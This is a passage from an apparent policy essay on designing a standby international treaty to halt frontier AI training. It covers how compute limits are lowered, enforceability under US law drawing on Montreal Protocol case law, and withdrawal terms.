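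A government whose companies are ahead could abuse this rule. Two years of the largest permitted cuts would lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 6.25 × 10^22, and the rival government could not raise it alone. The treaty should therefore set a floor for one-sided cuts, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, and require both governments' votes to go below it.

Each reduction, like activation, needs a rule for unfinished runs. The Montreal Protocol had such a rule for unfinished factories. It let certain countries count a new factory's output towards their allowance only if they had provided for the factory in national legislation before 1987 and had contracted for it or begun building it before 16 September 1987, the day the protocol was signed. They also had to complete the factory by the end of 1990 and stay below a ceiling on consumption per person. A halt treaty could similarly let developers finish runs that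 inspectors had approved before the reduction was proposed, up to the old limit and by a fixed date.

Most reductions to the limit should take place while the treaty is dormant, because no company would lose a training run and governments don't yet know whose companies will be ahead when the halt begins. But the MIRI draft's emergency power would be of little use then. It applies only when inaction poses a security risk, and leaving a dormant limit unchanged poses little immediate risk because the limit doesn't restrain anyone yet. A standby treaty would have to let the technical body lower the limit when it would be too high if the halt began that day.

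### Whether American courts would enforce a new number

Even if the treaty body lowers the limit for every party, US law may still leave an American company free to ignore the change. This problem arose in the methyl bromide case, over an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule for the 2005 exemptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that the rule authorised all the new production that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had allowed, without first subtracting existing stocks. It argued that this violated two decisions the parties had made after ratification.

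Randolph and Edwards were two of the three federal appeals judges who ruled on the case in August 2006. The court accepted that NRDC could sue, since two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer because of the rule. But it ruled against NRDC, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court thought this would raise serious constitutional questions, and noted that the Supreme Court had not settled whether judges can enforce the decisions of such bodies.

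The ruling does not cover adjustments. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and Congress had included "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto" in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol. But Congress has not always accepted future changes in advance. For methyl bromide, it later told EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the one in force on 21 October 1998, so a later adjustment could not by itself have required EPA to go further.

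The parties' decisions can still take effect in US law through domestic rules. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006), the rule for the following year's exemptions, relied on the agency's authority under the Clean Air Act and reflected the parties' latest decisions. A halt treaty would need a similar law, which should require an agency to put each new limit into a binding rule within a few weeks. Otherwise, a company accused of exceeding a lowered limit could argue that only the original number was law. Congress should pass this law before the treaty enters into force, because a crisis would leave little time. A court might still find that Congress had delegated too much authority, and the 2006 ruling would help a company's lawyers argue this.

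A schedule in the treaty text is safer. If the Senate consents to a treaty that lowers the limit by a factor of three every year, it has seen every future limit. An index based on experiments is less certain, because the Senate would know the method but not the results.

### Binding governments to numbers they have not seen

Governments may object to automatic change for reasons other than constitutional law. Choosing a number is partly political, as War on the Rocks shows with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground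 tests.

A FLOP limit involves a similar judgement. Experts can measure how much more a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves than it did three years earlier, but they cannot determine how much risk China should accept in return for better medical models. A government therefore has good reason not to give an international body unlimited power over the number. But if every change needs each government's consent, any disagreement leaves the number fixed while training methods improve, and the limit weakens without any government having agreed to weaken it.

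Drafters can answer much of the objection by fixing a range in the treaty. The limit would start at 10^24 FLOP and fall according to a schedule. The technical body could speed up or slow down the decline, but could never set the limit above 10^24 or below 10^22. The United States and China could stop a scheduled cut only by acting jointly. Setting a limit outside the range would require an amendment and ratification. A government that ratified this treaty would not know in advance the exact limit on activation day, but it would have accepted the whole range.

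A government that expects to dislike the next reduction could still withdraw, and it would lose little by doing so while the treaty is dormant. Few governments would sign a standby treaty that made them surrender their chips to leave. But the notice period gives the other parties some protection. If withdrawal takes 12 months and the parties can activate the halt in two, a government that gives notice because it sees a halt coming would still be bound for the halt's first ten months.
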